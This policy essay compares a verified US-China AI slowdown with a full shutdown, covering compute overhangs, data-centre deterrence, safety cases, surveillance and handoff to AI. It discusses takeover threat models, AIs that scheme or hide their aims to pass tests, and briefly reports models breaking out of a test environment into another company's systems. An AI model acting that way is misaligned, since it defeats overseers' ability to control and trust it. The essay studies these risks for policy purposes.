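Small differences in stability therefore matter a lot. If a clear rule reduced the shutdown's chance of failure from a half to a third, Plan A would lose its advantage even if its AI were perfectly safe. If the shutdown needed twice as long and the yearly risk was the same, Plan A could involve nearly twice as much risk as in the starting example and still do as well as the shutdown. Nobody has good evidence about which of these effects would be larger.

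*w* could also differ between the plans. A shutdown that held would give people more time to check their work before they launched anything, but it would expose them to other dangers for longer. *w* also depends on what counts as a good outcome. Some supporters of a shutdown expect Plan A to leave people alive but permanently without control over most of the future. Anyone who agrees and considers that a failure should give Plan A a lower *w*. If *w* were 0.85 under Plan A and 0.95 under Plan S, the limit in the starting example would fall from 14% to 7%.

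All of these cases assume that people would be in a better position after a failed Plan A than after a failed shutdown. Lifland thinks so because, if either deal dissolved after three years, Plan A would have produced a lot of useful alignment research with the help of better AIs, and Plan S much less. But Plan A would also leave behind far more computing power, which Forethought compares to dry tinder. If that extra computing power made *a* no larger than *s*, and the plans were otherwise equal, the limit on *r* would be zero.

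## What stored-up computing power does if the agreement fails

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique of Plan A in July 2026, expects that if Plan A fails, the race that follows will be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then studies it from huge structures of dry tinder.

Such a store of unused capacity is usually called a compute overhang. Once the limits end, progress is quick because nobody has to wait for chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the same pattern in the World Wide Web, which spread fast because many homes and offices already had computers and modems.

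### How much faster a race would go

In *AI 2040*, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that. Davidson rounds this to a 100-fold increase by the start of 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase therefore makes it about 25 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold increase makes it about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

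The 2040 figure depends on how quickly compute grows late in the decade. The low end of the scenario's range gives a speed-up of about 240 times, and the high end about 1,600. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a milder example, saying that companies a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

More chips can't shorten some experiments. If a test takes a week, researchers can run a thousand versions at once but still have to wait a week for the results. The table applies Davidson's speed-ups to an explosion that would have taken a year, but leaves unchanged the part that extra compute can't shorten.

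| Share of the year that compute can't shorten | Collapse in 2033 | Collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 32 days | 19 days |
| 20% | 85 days | 73 days |

So even a little unavoidable waiting rules out an explosion in a day. It makes less difference to the 2033 figure, since the explosion still takes only about a month with 5% of the year spent waiting. The AI Futures Project's estimate already allows for some delay, because speed rises less than compute, but nobody has tested it over a 10,000-fold increase.

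A country that broke the deal could also start almost immediately to use all the published algorithms that regulators had banned. More countries and companies would be able to do this, because the plan helps many of them catch up. Davidson fears that each would then be tempted to move first, in case another was about to.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would have been anyway. If a race already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, speeding it up could add at most one percentage point. But suppose the risk without a deal is only 10%, because a shortage of compute would prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion. Plan A would remove that shortage. If the deal's collapse then carried a 50% risk, a deal with an even chance of collapsing would carry a risk of at least 25%, compared with 10% for no deal. People who are moderately worried about AI therefore have more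 reason to fear the extra chips than people who are nearly certain of disaster.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Davidson raised the problem in comments on a draft of *AI 2040*. The plan addresses it with mutually assured compute destruction, a version of MAIM in which each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began.

Kokotajlo describes two ways of doing this and would use both. Engineers could design American chips to run only while they keep receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips to run only while they keep receiving one from America. Governments might suspect that someone could get round these controls, so America would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to America.

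If the deal broke down, Chinese troops could march into the American data centres in Mongolia. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy their chips first so that the troops couldn't take them, and he expects the same in Canada. This would be very expensive, but he thinks it less likely to start a world war than Chinese missile strikes on data centres in northern Virginia.

One of the scenario's co-authors thinks that if the data centres were far from the rival, it would be more likely that a battle would break out over them, that the owner would manage to keep them, or that nobody would bother to destroy them. Any of these outcomes would leave dangerous amounts of compute in use.

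Each country would also keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach. According to Forethought, the reserves would match each country's share of compute before the deal: 80% for America, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. If the chips outside the reserves were destroyed, the world should return to roughly the old balance of power. Over time, countries might add chips that have a safer model's weights built in and can run only that model.

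### Whether anyone could act in time

Davidson first questions how quickly anyone would notice a breach. A three-day delay is a fifth of a 15-day intelligence explosion, but much longer than a 14-hour one. Even a cheat that lost its data centres could gain an advantage if it had already copied its new weights and algorithms elsewhere, because it would start the race to rebuild with a far better AI than anyone else's.

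A determined government would prepare for this by sabotaging the monitoring, starting an intelligence explosion in secret, continually sending the results out of the data centre, and getting ready to attack its rival's data centres as soon as anyone noticed. It could also set millions of expert-level AIs to look for holes in the monitoring. Davidson suggests every country should train its AIs to refuse such work, but he admits this is awkward because the people who strengthen the monitoring have to look for the same holes.

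Kokotajlo's answer is total research transparency. Monthly audits would give a company a month between visits in which to cheat, whereas if the public could read a data centre's records as they appeared, rival companies and governments would see dangerous work about as early as possible. This is a good safeguard against a company that breaks the rules openly or disguises dangerous research as something harmless, but a weaker one against a government that has learned to falsify the records.

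After detecting a breach, the other side would still have to destroy the chips. By then, the cheating country might have disabled the switches, disrupted its rival's forces and flown in troops to defend the data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country's military from the area around its own data centres.

The arrangement also gets harder with more than two powers. Suppose Europe catches up and puts some of its data centres within reach of America and others within reach of China. America could not destroy all of Europe's compute by itself, so it would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also break the deal together, and America could not stop them.

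The host countries would have their own interests. Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states, and says that making data centres vulnerable does not necessarily make a deal stable. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there, particularly if Canada was chosen because America could easily attack the sites. Mowshowitz thinks good enough economic terms would solve this. Kokotajlo would choose another country, and notes that a host would gain real power because it could destroy the data centres too. But any replacement for Canada would have to be just as exposed to American forces, and few countries are.

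### Whether anyone would want to

Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy the data centres would decide not to. Under nuclear deterrence, America doesn't attack Russia because Russia would retaliate. By the same reasoning, even if America broke the deal, China shouldn't destroy America's data centres, because America would then destroy China's.

Suppose America starts an intelligence explosion. China can carry out the threat, in which case both countries lose their new data centres, or it can join the race and keep its own. Carrying out the threat brings a certain and immediate loss, while the danger it prevents is uncertain. China would also have to destroy America's robots and chip factories, because they could quickly replace the lost chips, and America would do the same to China. Davidson calculates that this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

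Businesses would resist this fiercely. He points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips, when far less was at stake. America's biggest technology companies are already spending about $670 billion on compute this year, or 2% of GDP, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026).

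As a rough calculation, suppose Chinese leaders thought that losing so much of the economy would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. They should then act only if doing so would reduce the chance of a takeover by more than 10 percentage points. If they thought the loss was three-tenths as bad, the threshold would be 30 points. The threshold would rise as the economy came to depend more on AI and robots, but the explosion they were trying to prevent would also be faster.

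Kokotajlo agrees that destroying the compute would be a huge loss but says that this is deliberate. If the loss were small, governments would threaten it in tariff disputes. He gives the example of a Chinese company developing AI that learns continually on the job, which existing safety methods might not be able to handle. If the Chinese regulator allowed it, America might respond with tariffs or other ordinary pressure, but it probably wouldn't destroy all of China's compute. He expects that somebody would stop the most frightening research, while moderately frightening research would go on.

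Kokotajlo also accepts that the threat could fail. Suppose alignment research has made real progress, a new American president favours AI, and some companies say they can now reach superintelligence safely. Other governments think the companies are probably right but aren't sure. They might be "too chicken" to wreck their economies over a danger that will probably not arise, and America would go ahead. He still thinks this would be much better than the present course, because people would have had several more years to study the problem, and governments that were truly frightened would have acted.

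The last part of that answer assumes that governments are frightened when they should be. A government could misjudge the danger, or still be arguing about it when the intelligence explosion ended. The threat therefore works best against a breach that is open, alarming and fairly slow, and after several years of chip building, a breach might be none of these.

Davidson suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, people could hand the decision to very reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres if they detected a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would have almost a 10% chance of destroying much of the economy by mistake within a decade. People would also have to trust these systems before they had finished solving alignment.

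### Fewer chips and better software

Davidson would start by having governments ban new data centres and chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal failed, companies could build chips again, but it would take them a long time. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative plan" and says he would be very happy with it.

He has several reasons for preferring more chips, including the safety tax. If the safest kind of AI needs ten times as much compute, Plan A's fivefold annual growth could supply that in less than a year and a half, whereas with a fixed stock of chips the same choice would make everything ten times slower. He also suspects that most of the danger comes from new kinds of AI rather than larger versions of a familiar kind. And with few new chips, the economy would gain less from AI unless the AI became much more capable.

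Better software would also leak. Davidson thinks stronger security could reduce this, and that companies could favour algorithms that only work at a very large scale. They could also design their software and chips to fit each other so closely that the software would run badly on a hidden project's machines. Commenters on the Forethought critique add that software is less predictable than hardware, since somebody might invent an AI that learns from much less data, and that governments would have to agree on which research was dangerous.

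Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he argues for beginning with software because it keeps more options open. People will learn over time whether they can destroy data centres quickly, find hidden projects and understand new kinds of AI. If they freeze hardware, they can still build more later, though this will take a while. Reversing a buildup that they find they can't control would mean destroying enormously valuable property.

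This is a good argument about chips, but it leaves out software. Governments can destroy a data centre, though with heavy losses, but they can't erase knowledge of an algorithm. If a deal failed after ten years, the world would not be back where it started, whether software had improved or chips had accumulated. With ten years of better software, companies would be much closer to superintelligence but would progress from there at roughly the old speed. With ten years of more chips, they might have further to go but would progress much faster.

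Governments could also cap the increase in compute at an intermediate level, such as tenfold. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold increase would shorten a one-year intelligence explosion to about ten weeks, compared with two weeks for a 100-fold increase. A tenfold increase would still provide enough compute for a tenfold safety tax. This cap would give up much of the economic boom in *AI 2040*, but it would rely less on a threat that governments might not carry out.

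### What a shutdown would leave behind

A shutdown can create an overhang too. If companies stop training new models but factories keep making chips for everything else, those chips will be available for training when the shutdown ends. The next table applies the same estimate to several kinds of halt. It covers only the number of chips, not waiting time, better chip designs or better algorithms.

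| What happens to the chips | Stock when the halt fails | How long a one-year explosion would take |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces them, and nine in ten wear out | A tenth | 5 years |
| Factories only replace worn-out chips | Unchanged | 1 year |
| The stock grows 5% a year for 20 years | 2.7 times | 6 months |
| The stock doubles every year for 5 years | 32 times | 32 days |
| The stock grows 20% a year for 20 years | 38 times | 4 weeks |

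A halt that doesn't limit chip production could therefore become nearly as dangerous as Plan A was in 2033. This is a problem for Lifland's version of Plan S, which doesn't specify the supply of chips. MIRI's treaty does better because its Council could cap production, but even "modest growth" adds up over several decades.

Improvements in algorithms could also accumulate during a halt. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, five years of research would cut the calculations needed to train a given model about 240-fold. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since researchers could not test their ideas in large training runs, but a halt that allowed this research would still end with a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

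If governments had dismantled chip production, they could revive the deal while the factories were being rebuilt. One reader replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement guesses that rebuilding and then training the most advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. Dismantling the factories would protect people less if a superintelligence needs few chips, because the surviving chips might be enough. Kokotajlo points out that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could build one in two years should expect today's big companies to do it in a few months. If a small project could do that, a failed Plan A would be even more dangerous.

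A failed shutdown would at least leave everyone further from superintelligence than a failed Plan A. Under Plan A, compute has grown about a thousandfold by 2035, when the second pause begins. With that much compute, going from top-expert-level AI to superintelligence would take half a day instead of two months, not counting any time spent waiting. Governments would have more time to notice a race after a shutdown.

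But they might have learned little about alignment by then. Kokotajlo's team has run about ten tabletop games in which America and China start by agreeing in principle to something like Plan A. In one, the players limited compute severely without being able to see what companies used it for. Few people could work with the AIs, and alignment research made little progress. After a couple of years, a new American government removed the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo says roughly two games went this way. These games illustrate how a halt could end in disaster even without a large stock of new chips, because everyone had waited without preparing, though a handful of games run by Plan A's own designers can't establish how likely this outcome is.

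### The balance of power after a collapse

Davidson's other large worry is that a failed Plan A would strengthen China. America now has a big lead in compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share at almost three-quarters of the world total in May 2025. Under Plan A, China and other countries would gain ground, as these figures from Forethought show.

| | America | China | Rest of the world | American compute for each unit of Chinese compute |
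|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves, matching shares before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 |
| All compute in 2040, if the deal holds until then | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 |

If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would enter the race with over half as much compute as America and all the published algorithms. If both sides carried out the threatened destruction, America would get back its ten-to-one advantage, but China would keep the algorithms and probably some of the world's best chip technology. Its stronger industrial base might also let it rebuild faster. Davidson finds it very plausible that China would end up dominant and thinks this would probably mean a single dictator ruling the world.

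Kokotajlo replies that America keeps its lead in compute throughout the scenario. It does keep its lead over China, but its share of the world's compute falls from most to about a third. Other countries together hold the largest share, so which side they take might matter more than China's gains. If countries with a third of that share sided with America, they and America would together have half the world's compute.

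The figures also make the threat of destruction more believable from America than from China. Carrying it out after the other side broke the deal would restore America's old advantage, but China would have to give up a fairly strong position and return to being ten times weaker. An American government that felt its lead slipping might be tempted to carry out the threat even if China had kept the rules. A more equal division of the reserves would reduce that temptation, but it would also make China stronger if the deal failed.

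Davidson doesn't consider any of this decisive. He thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance, though he would like to see versions that keep the present balance. A shutdown that capped chip production would come closer to keeping that balance, since both countries' stocks would stay about where they were. Dismantling the industry might not, because America's lead rests largely on chips it already has. If everyone had to start again, the advantage could pass to whichever country was best at building factories.

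## Who decides when it is safe to go on

Governments would destroy data centres only in an emergency. Officials under Plan A would routinely have to decide whether a company could train its next model or use a new method. The fourth premise in the argument for Plan A is that these officials could tell safe steps from unsafe ones. Under a shutdown, they would have far fewer steps to judge.

### What a safety case has to show

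A company that wanted to train a more capable AI under Plan A would first have to write a safety case. In it, the company would predict what the new model could do, list the ways it might cause a catastrophe, and explain why each was unlikely. The explanation might be that the model is too weak to do the damage, that safeguards and monitoring would stop it if it tried, or that its training has made it unlikely to try.

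The argument that a model is safe because it is weak no longer holds as models approach top-expert level, where Plan A would rely on guards and monitoring. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors told a sceptic that if guards could not contain a top-expert-level AI, governments would have to pause at a lower level. That would depend on somebody noticing the problem in time.

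A safety case has to cover training and testing as well as release. OpenAI's models were still in an internal test environment when they broke out and got into Hugging Face's systems. A safety case can also go out of date. Much of the evidence comes from studying a model before release, so regulators could infer little from it about a model that kept learning new skills afterward.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged companies to start writing and sharing safety cases, but warned that the field needed significant research into new safety techniques and that developers and regulators still had to build the capacity to review the cases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the remaining problems by cause: scientists disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or people agree on what to do but don't do it well. More staff would help mainly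 with poor execution. Even a very large regulator would have to guess whether an AI is scheming if experts can't agree on what would show that it isn't.

### One rule or several hundred decisions

Plan A's regulators would have to judge much more than finished models. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, America and China would need to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous and when some risk is worth taking. They would also have to decide whether to allow particular algorithms, such as one that learns from less data but is also easier to understand, and which safety research is useful enough to justify any capability it adds. A shutdown would require no new safety cases while it lasted.

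If 30 companies each asked to train two new models a year for five years, regulators would have to make 300 decisions. In the earlier illustrative comparison, Plan A did better than a shutdown if its more capable AI added less than about a 14% risk of catastrophe. To stay below that, regulators could approve a catastrophic model at most about once in 2,000 decisions. This limit may be too strict, because a company that reaches a level others have already reached safely adds less danger than the first one did. If the only decisions that matter are ten increases in the ceiling, regulators could be wrong at most about once in 67 decisions. Even that would be hard for a new agency judging something nobody has built.

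One supporter of a shutdown, replying to Lifland, describes Plan S as a rule against training new AI until there is a very strong consensus in favour. They think Plan A makes sense only if governments are surprisingly good at fine distinctions, and would be somewhat reassured if corruption in the US government fell sharply after the 2028 election. A clear limit is also easier to defend, because a company can dispute whether a training run is unsafe but not whether it is large.

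Officials may want to accept the company's argument. *AI 2040* describes several ways Plan A could fail. In some, the monitoring works but people explain away what it finds, as when regulators defer too much to the companies, or leaders approve a flawed safety case because they are too confident of their own success. Governments would also have money at stake, since permit fees would help pay for the citizen's dividend.

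A halt would also need some judgement. Under MIRI's draft treaty, officials would have to rule on exceptions and decide which research made AI more capable in general. Their mistakes would usually do less harm, because the models would be weaker. But when the halt ended, regulators would still face the hardest decision, whether it was safe to go on. After 20 years of refusing permission, they would have no experience of granting it. Plan A's regulators could practise on weaker models and learn from mistakes that people survived. This is an advantage if the mistakes are visible. If an AI hid its aims and passed their tests, regulators would only learn to trust those tests when they shouldn't.

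### When governments disagree

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project complains that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor and destroy compute, but not how they would agree on what to allow. In the scenario, Chinese regulators accept AI that learns on the job, while American regulators want to ban it. The President calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. Countries generally ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, but those with more bargaining power have more say.

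The critic argues that people make agreements largely to replace this kind of contest. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, take disputes to a panel so that the stronger side doesn't automatically win. Without a similar process, Plan A might amount to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Nuclear deterrence at least has a clear trigger, because radar can detect missiles, whereas the decision to destroy data centres would depend on agreement among experts who are known to disagree.

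One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better idea, and still considered openness and deterrence a big improvement on the present. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers a race, but a less convincing one to supporters of MIRI's treaty, under which America and China have to agree before anyone can lift the halt. Formal procedures can also fail. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because America blocked the appointment of new judges. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could bind an American project, but China would have no reason to obey it.

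Whether a method is allowed while it is in dispute may matter more than who votes. If it stays illegal until both governments accept it, each can delay the other's companies by objecting, and Plan A could turn into a shutdown. Plan A could turn back into a race if companies may use the method until both governments object.

### A method that looks harmless

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined a case that shows how a dispute might go when nobody is very alarmed. An Indian company uses new training data that makes its AI smoother to use and perhaps more capable, though standard tests don't show it. India's regulator approves, foreign academics object, and other companies probably copy the method before the American regulator can act. The American regulator is still small, and 50 of its 200 staff joined to protect fish from a data centre in the ocean. A month later,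 researchers find signs that the method may make models more inclined to scheme. After another month, the American regulator asks the President to have the method withdrawn everywhere, but he is busy with a war in the Middle East.

In an open race, the company would probably keep its data secret while its rivals tried to work out what it had done. Academics could complain, but foreign governments would have no agreed right to inspect the model.

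Under Plan A, openness would help, but less than usual, because the plan keeps some training data secret. One of the scenario's authors says in the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that most of the data would be secret. Outsiders could still ask an AI to examine the data and buy computing time to test the model before and after the new training. They might learn fairly quickly whether it had become more capable. If governments settled for auditing by outside specialists, which *Total research transparency would be nice* considers more likely, academics would have to rely on the auditors.

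Even if the improvement were proven, governments would still have to decide how to respond. America could stop its own companies from copying the method and put pressure on India, but nobody would destroy the world's data centres over an AI that was slightly too capable. If governments tolerated one such improvement a month, and each made training 5% more efficient, training would be about 19 times as efficient after five years. At the unregulated rate that Scher and colleagues cite, it would be about 240 times as efficient. The rules would have roughly halved the pace of progress, which is about the most the commenter expects from them.

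During the opening pause of Lifland's Plan S, the method would be illegal if it made the model more capable, whatever the company intended. The academics would only have to show that the model had improved, not that the improvement was dangerous. Once development resumed, the same dispute could arise as under Plan A, but slower progress would leave more time to settle it.

MIRI's inspectors would first check how much training the company had done. The treaty forbids adding more than 10^23 calculations to a large existing model, but making a chatbot smoother might take far fewer. Even under a halt, then, officials would have to make a difficult judgement about whether the company had broken the limits on research by finding a better way to train general-purpose AI. But the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limit immediately for 30 days, and other companies could not scale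 the method up with more chips and data. Plan A could include the same emergency power. A short suspension in every country would give academics time to test the model before others copied the method, and would be too brief to do a competitor much harm.

### State power and surveillance

Ramez Naam, whom thezvi quotes, accepts that the scenario is meant to prevent authoritarianism, but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He thinks they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect Americans' freedom of speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He would accept outside audits, but wants power to remain divided among private companies and governments. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, says past horrors depended more often on state institutions than on commerce. He objects that Plan A's monitoring would catch countries that broke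 the deal but would not prevent governments from abusing it.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that American officials can already see into data centres, take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or use export controls to block a model. Under Plan A, the public could see the evidence behind such decisions, and regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research and use tradeable permits for some other limits. But the reply overstates how freely a president can act today. As one commenter points out, exercising these powers uses up political capital, and the government might lose in court. Monitoring equipment in every data centre would make abuse easier.

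The better defence is that a race would concentrate power even more. Vitalik Buterin notes that many of Plan A's critics don't seem to fear superintelligence itself, although it could leave people with no hard power at all. Under Plan A's pause button, any of two to five powers could trigger a worldwide loss of computing that would hurt its own economy too. Buterin considers this much better than a button that lets a few powers cut off their enemies while exempting themselves. Naam is right that Plan A would give governments a lot of power for little benefit if AI remains an ordinary technology. But if superintelligence is near, leaving AI alone would probably not keep power divided.

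Surveillance is harder to defend. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would let companies handle low-risk requests without keeping records, but only AIs behind the frontier could offer a full guarantee of this. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives the worldwide limits as the equivalent of 100,000 H100s with a full guarantee, 100 million with a probabilistic one and 100 billion with none. If the world reached all three limits, only about one chip in a million would come with the full guarantee. Governments would have the technical means to read almost everything else, including business plans and election strategies. The threat to destroy data centres is meant to keep both countries in the deal, but nothing comparable would make them keep the privacy rules.

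Plan A would also ban new advanced models with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Few people do this now, but the critic compares it to strong encryption, which protects people best when so many use it that it doesn't look suspicious. A co-author of the AI Futures Project's scenario replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban and with far more private computing. But such models would probably eventually help terrorists engineer pandemics, and people would have to rely on better defences to prevent the worst outcomes. Another commenter hopes companies unable to compete on capability would compete on privacy instead.

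The critic thinks open models are unlikely to survive a race either, because governments would probably ban them. The author concedes that only Plan S has a serious claim to be better than Plan A on surveillance. During a halt, inspectors would not need to read anyone's data, but MIRI's treaty would track leading researchers. Over several decades, officials might also have to monitor everyday use of the best models and even home computers.

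A reader of the same critique thinks only Plan S can avoid concentrating power, because the governments in charge of any plan that shares power widely would have reason to choose a similar plan that lets them keep more of it. America and China could, for example, adopt Plan A without its privacy rules. The author answers that several governments, some of them democracies, would still be far better than a single dictator. A shutdown could also concentrate power, since its leading members would control the world's chips and could attack countries that refused to join. But they would not have top-expert-level AI to help them keep power.

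### How fast to hand over

In *AI 2040*, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the handoff follows in 2040. Richard Ngo, a researcher who commented on drafts of the scenario, finds this extremely abrupt. He argues that even if the experts were confident, most people could not understand and consent to the change so quickly. He also objects that a coordinated handoff would put international regulators in charge, because he thinks each country's citizens should decide how much influence AI has there. Mowshowitz agrees, and writes on thezvi that its authors would also prefer a slower handoff.

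A reader of the announcement asked why anyone would need to hurry if everything was in such good order by 2038. The main reason is that the deal might still collapse. The team's estimates imply that an agreement that has lasted five years has about a 17% chance of failing in the next five. Suppose the risk is the same after ten years and a failed deal still ends well half the time. If people are 90% sure that an immediate handoff would go well, five more years of work would have to raise that to about 98% to justify the wait. If they are 70% sure, the work would have to raise it only to 74%. A quick handoff therefore suits people who are already nearly certain it would go well, and this calculation gives no weight to public consent.

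A handoff could also go wrong without killing anyone. One critic, replying to Lifland, expects that if Plan A avoids extinction, it will almost certainly leave people permanently disempowered. They might be very rich by today's standards but would receive only "breadcrumbs" of the resources in the reachable universe. The critic thinks Plan S might be slightly worse than Plan A at preventing extinction but would be better at preventing disempowerment, because people would have more chances to take the problem seriously.

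*AI 2040* tries to avoid this by giving everyone a share of the resources in space and banning slavery and torture. But once people had handed over the means of enforcing these terms, they would depend on AIs to honour them. Fully aligned AIs would, and badly misaligned ones might not let people live at all. The critic's prediction therefore requires AIs that care enough about people to spare them but not enough to share much with them. Imperfect training could plausibly produce such AIs, but "almost certainly" is much too strong without evidence that it would.

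Regulators might approve a handoff of authority to AIs based on a safety case that covered only whether an AI would cause a catastrophe. They would also need to ask, before any handoff, whether people could still take that authority back. Governments could hand over one area at a time and make each transfer expire unless people renewed it. Even so, people might lose much of their bargaining power before the handoff began, since only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by 2036–37. Under a shutdown, employers and governments would still need most people's labour.

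## Whether governments would agree to either plan

Regulators would face these decisions only if governments first agreed to a deal, which Plan A's authors think probably won't happen. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports estimates from five of the six authors. The right-hand column gives Eli Lifland's guesses at how well each plan would work if a government tried it starting in early 2029.

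| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
| B: sabotage of China | 8–15% | 50% (version with military strikes) |
| Slowdown through American regulation alone | 8–25% | 45% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 10–20% | 40% |
| D: open race | 25–50% | 25% |

All five consider Plan D the most likely. They counted Plan S under "other", so their figures can't test the last premise in the argument for Plan A, which is that governments would accept a slowdown more readily than a shutdown.

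By Lifland's estimates, replacing Plan D with Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points, while a flawless shutdown could raise it by at most 75. A campaign for a shutdown would therefore be worth choosing only if it were at least 63% as likely to succeed as a campaign for Plan A. If a shutdown worked no better than Plan A, the campaign for it would have to be at least as likely to succeed.

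Kokotajlo has become slightly more hopeful since July. When he spoke in August to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the interviewer said he had raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut Plan D from 30% to 20% after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Only three of the ten points that Plan D lost went to Plan A, so he seems mainly to have become more confident that America will do something other than race flat out. The summary that Rodriguez and Cox published gives 5 to 20%, but for "Plan A (or something like it)", which covers more outcomes.

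### Terms that both countries might accept

China is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would spare it a probable defeat. In the scenario, Beijing is already worried about unemployment, unrest, rogue AI and what America would do with a superintelligence. But America may not offer a tie. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one commentator, Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality but would refuse a deal that made American superiority permanent. Another commentator expects America to insist on permanent superiority. Mowshowitz concedes that if both are right, probably no terms would suit both countries, though he adds that many agreements looked impossible before they were signed.

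Whether such terms exist depends largely on how frightened the two governments are. Suppose the winner of a race takes everything if it keeps control of its AI, and America has an 80% chance of winning. Suppose also that a deal has a 72% chance of ending well, in which case each country gets an agreed share of the benefits. The smallest share a country should accept is its chance of winning times the chance that the winner keeps control, divided by 72%.

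| What the governments believe | America's minimum | China's minimum | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner has a 25% chance of keeping control | 28% | 7% | Plenty |
| The winner has a 70% chance | 78% | 19% | Very little |
| The same, but China thinks it has a 40% chance of winning | 78% | 39% | None |
| The winner has a 90% chance | 100% | 25% | None |

*AI 2040* gives America 35% of the world's compute and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. If the benefits roughly match those shares, America would accept the deal only in the first row, where its leaders are as worried as Lifland. Real governments may fear losing more than they value winning, in which case both would accept smaller shares. But if both sides expect to control whatever they build, no division of chips would make the deal acceptable to both.

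A shutdown would postpone the division, because there would be no superintelligence to share. America would give up its chance of winning the race, but it would not have to publish its algorithms or help Chinese companies catch up. Some American hawks might find that easier to accept than Plan A. China would remain far behind in chips, though it would have less to fear from the gap if America couldn't use it to build a superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty would also give the two countries equal votes on its council. Under either plan, the hardest concession would be for America to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. In the scenario's versions of Plans B and C, America refuses to do so, and there is no deal.

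Other countries have more to gain from Plan A than from a shutdown. Hamamoto describes a branch of the scenario in which Britain, France, India, Japan and others push for an agreement that would let them build their own frontier AI, which a shutdown would forbid. They might still resent the terms, under which American adults each receive a dividend of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while people elsewhere average $1,200 and $9,000. Plan A calls this "a concession to political reality", but governments outside America also face political pressure at home, and Taiwan's cooperation is essential.

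### What governments did in 2026

President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage AI rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later, he ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). By November he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). Since the government now uses that phrase for all AI, he may have meant only that he likes AI. The new name could still make it harder to win support for a shutdown, because a ban on superintelligence now sounds like a ban on all AI, including chatbots.

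Trump has nevertheless agreed to talk to China about the risks. At their September summit, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described AI as a shared risk but expected the competition to continue. A dialogue doesn't commit either country to slow down, but it gives officials somewhere to discuss inspections.

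China has shown interest in cooperation beyond the new channel. Its top diplomat told reporters that Beijing is "accelerating the establishment of a global AI cooperation organization", according to a CNBC report that Semafor cites. This suggests China wants to help write the rules, but it doesn't show that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI or would agree to slow down.

Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he wants to the alliance between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries had been close to enemies, and Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project, yet their staffs stayed in constant contact and planned the war together. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side doing the same for AI, without a single grand treaty. The comparison is encouraging because the allies cooperated without trusting each other. It is weaker on motive,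 because neither government could doubt the threat from Germany, which had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on America.

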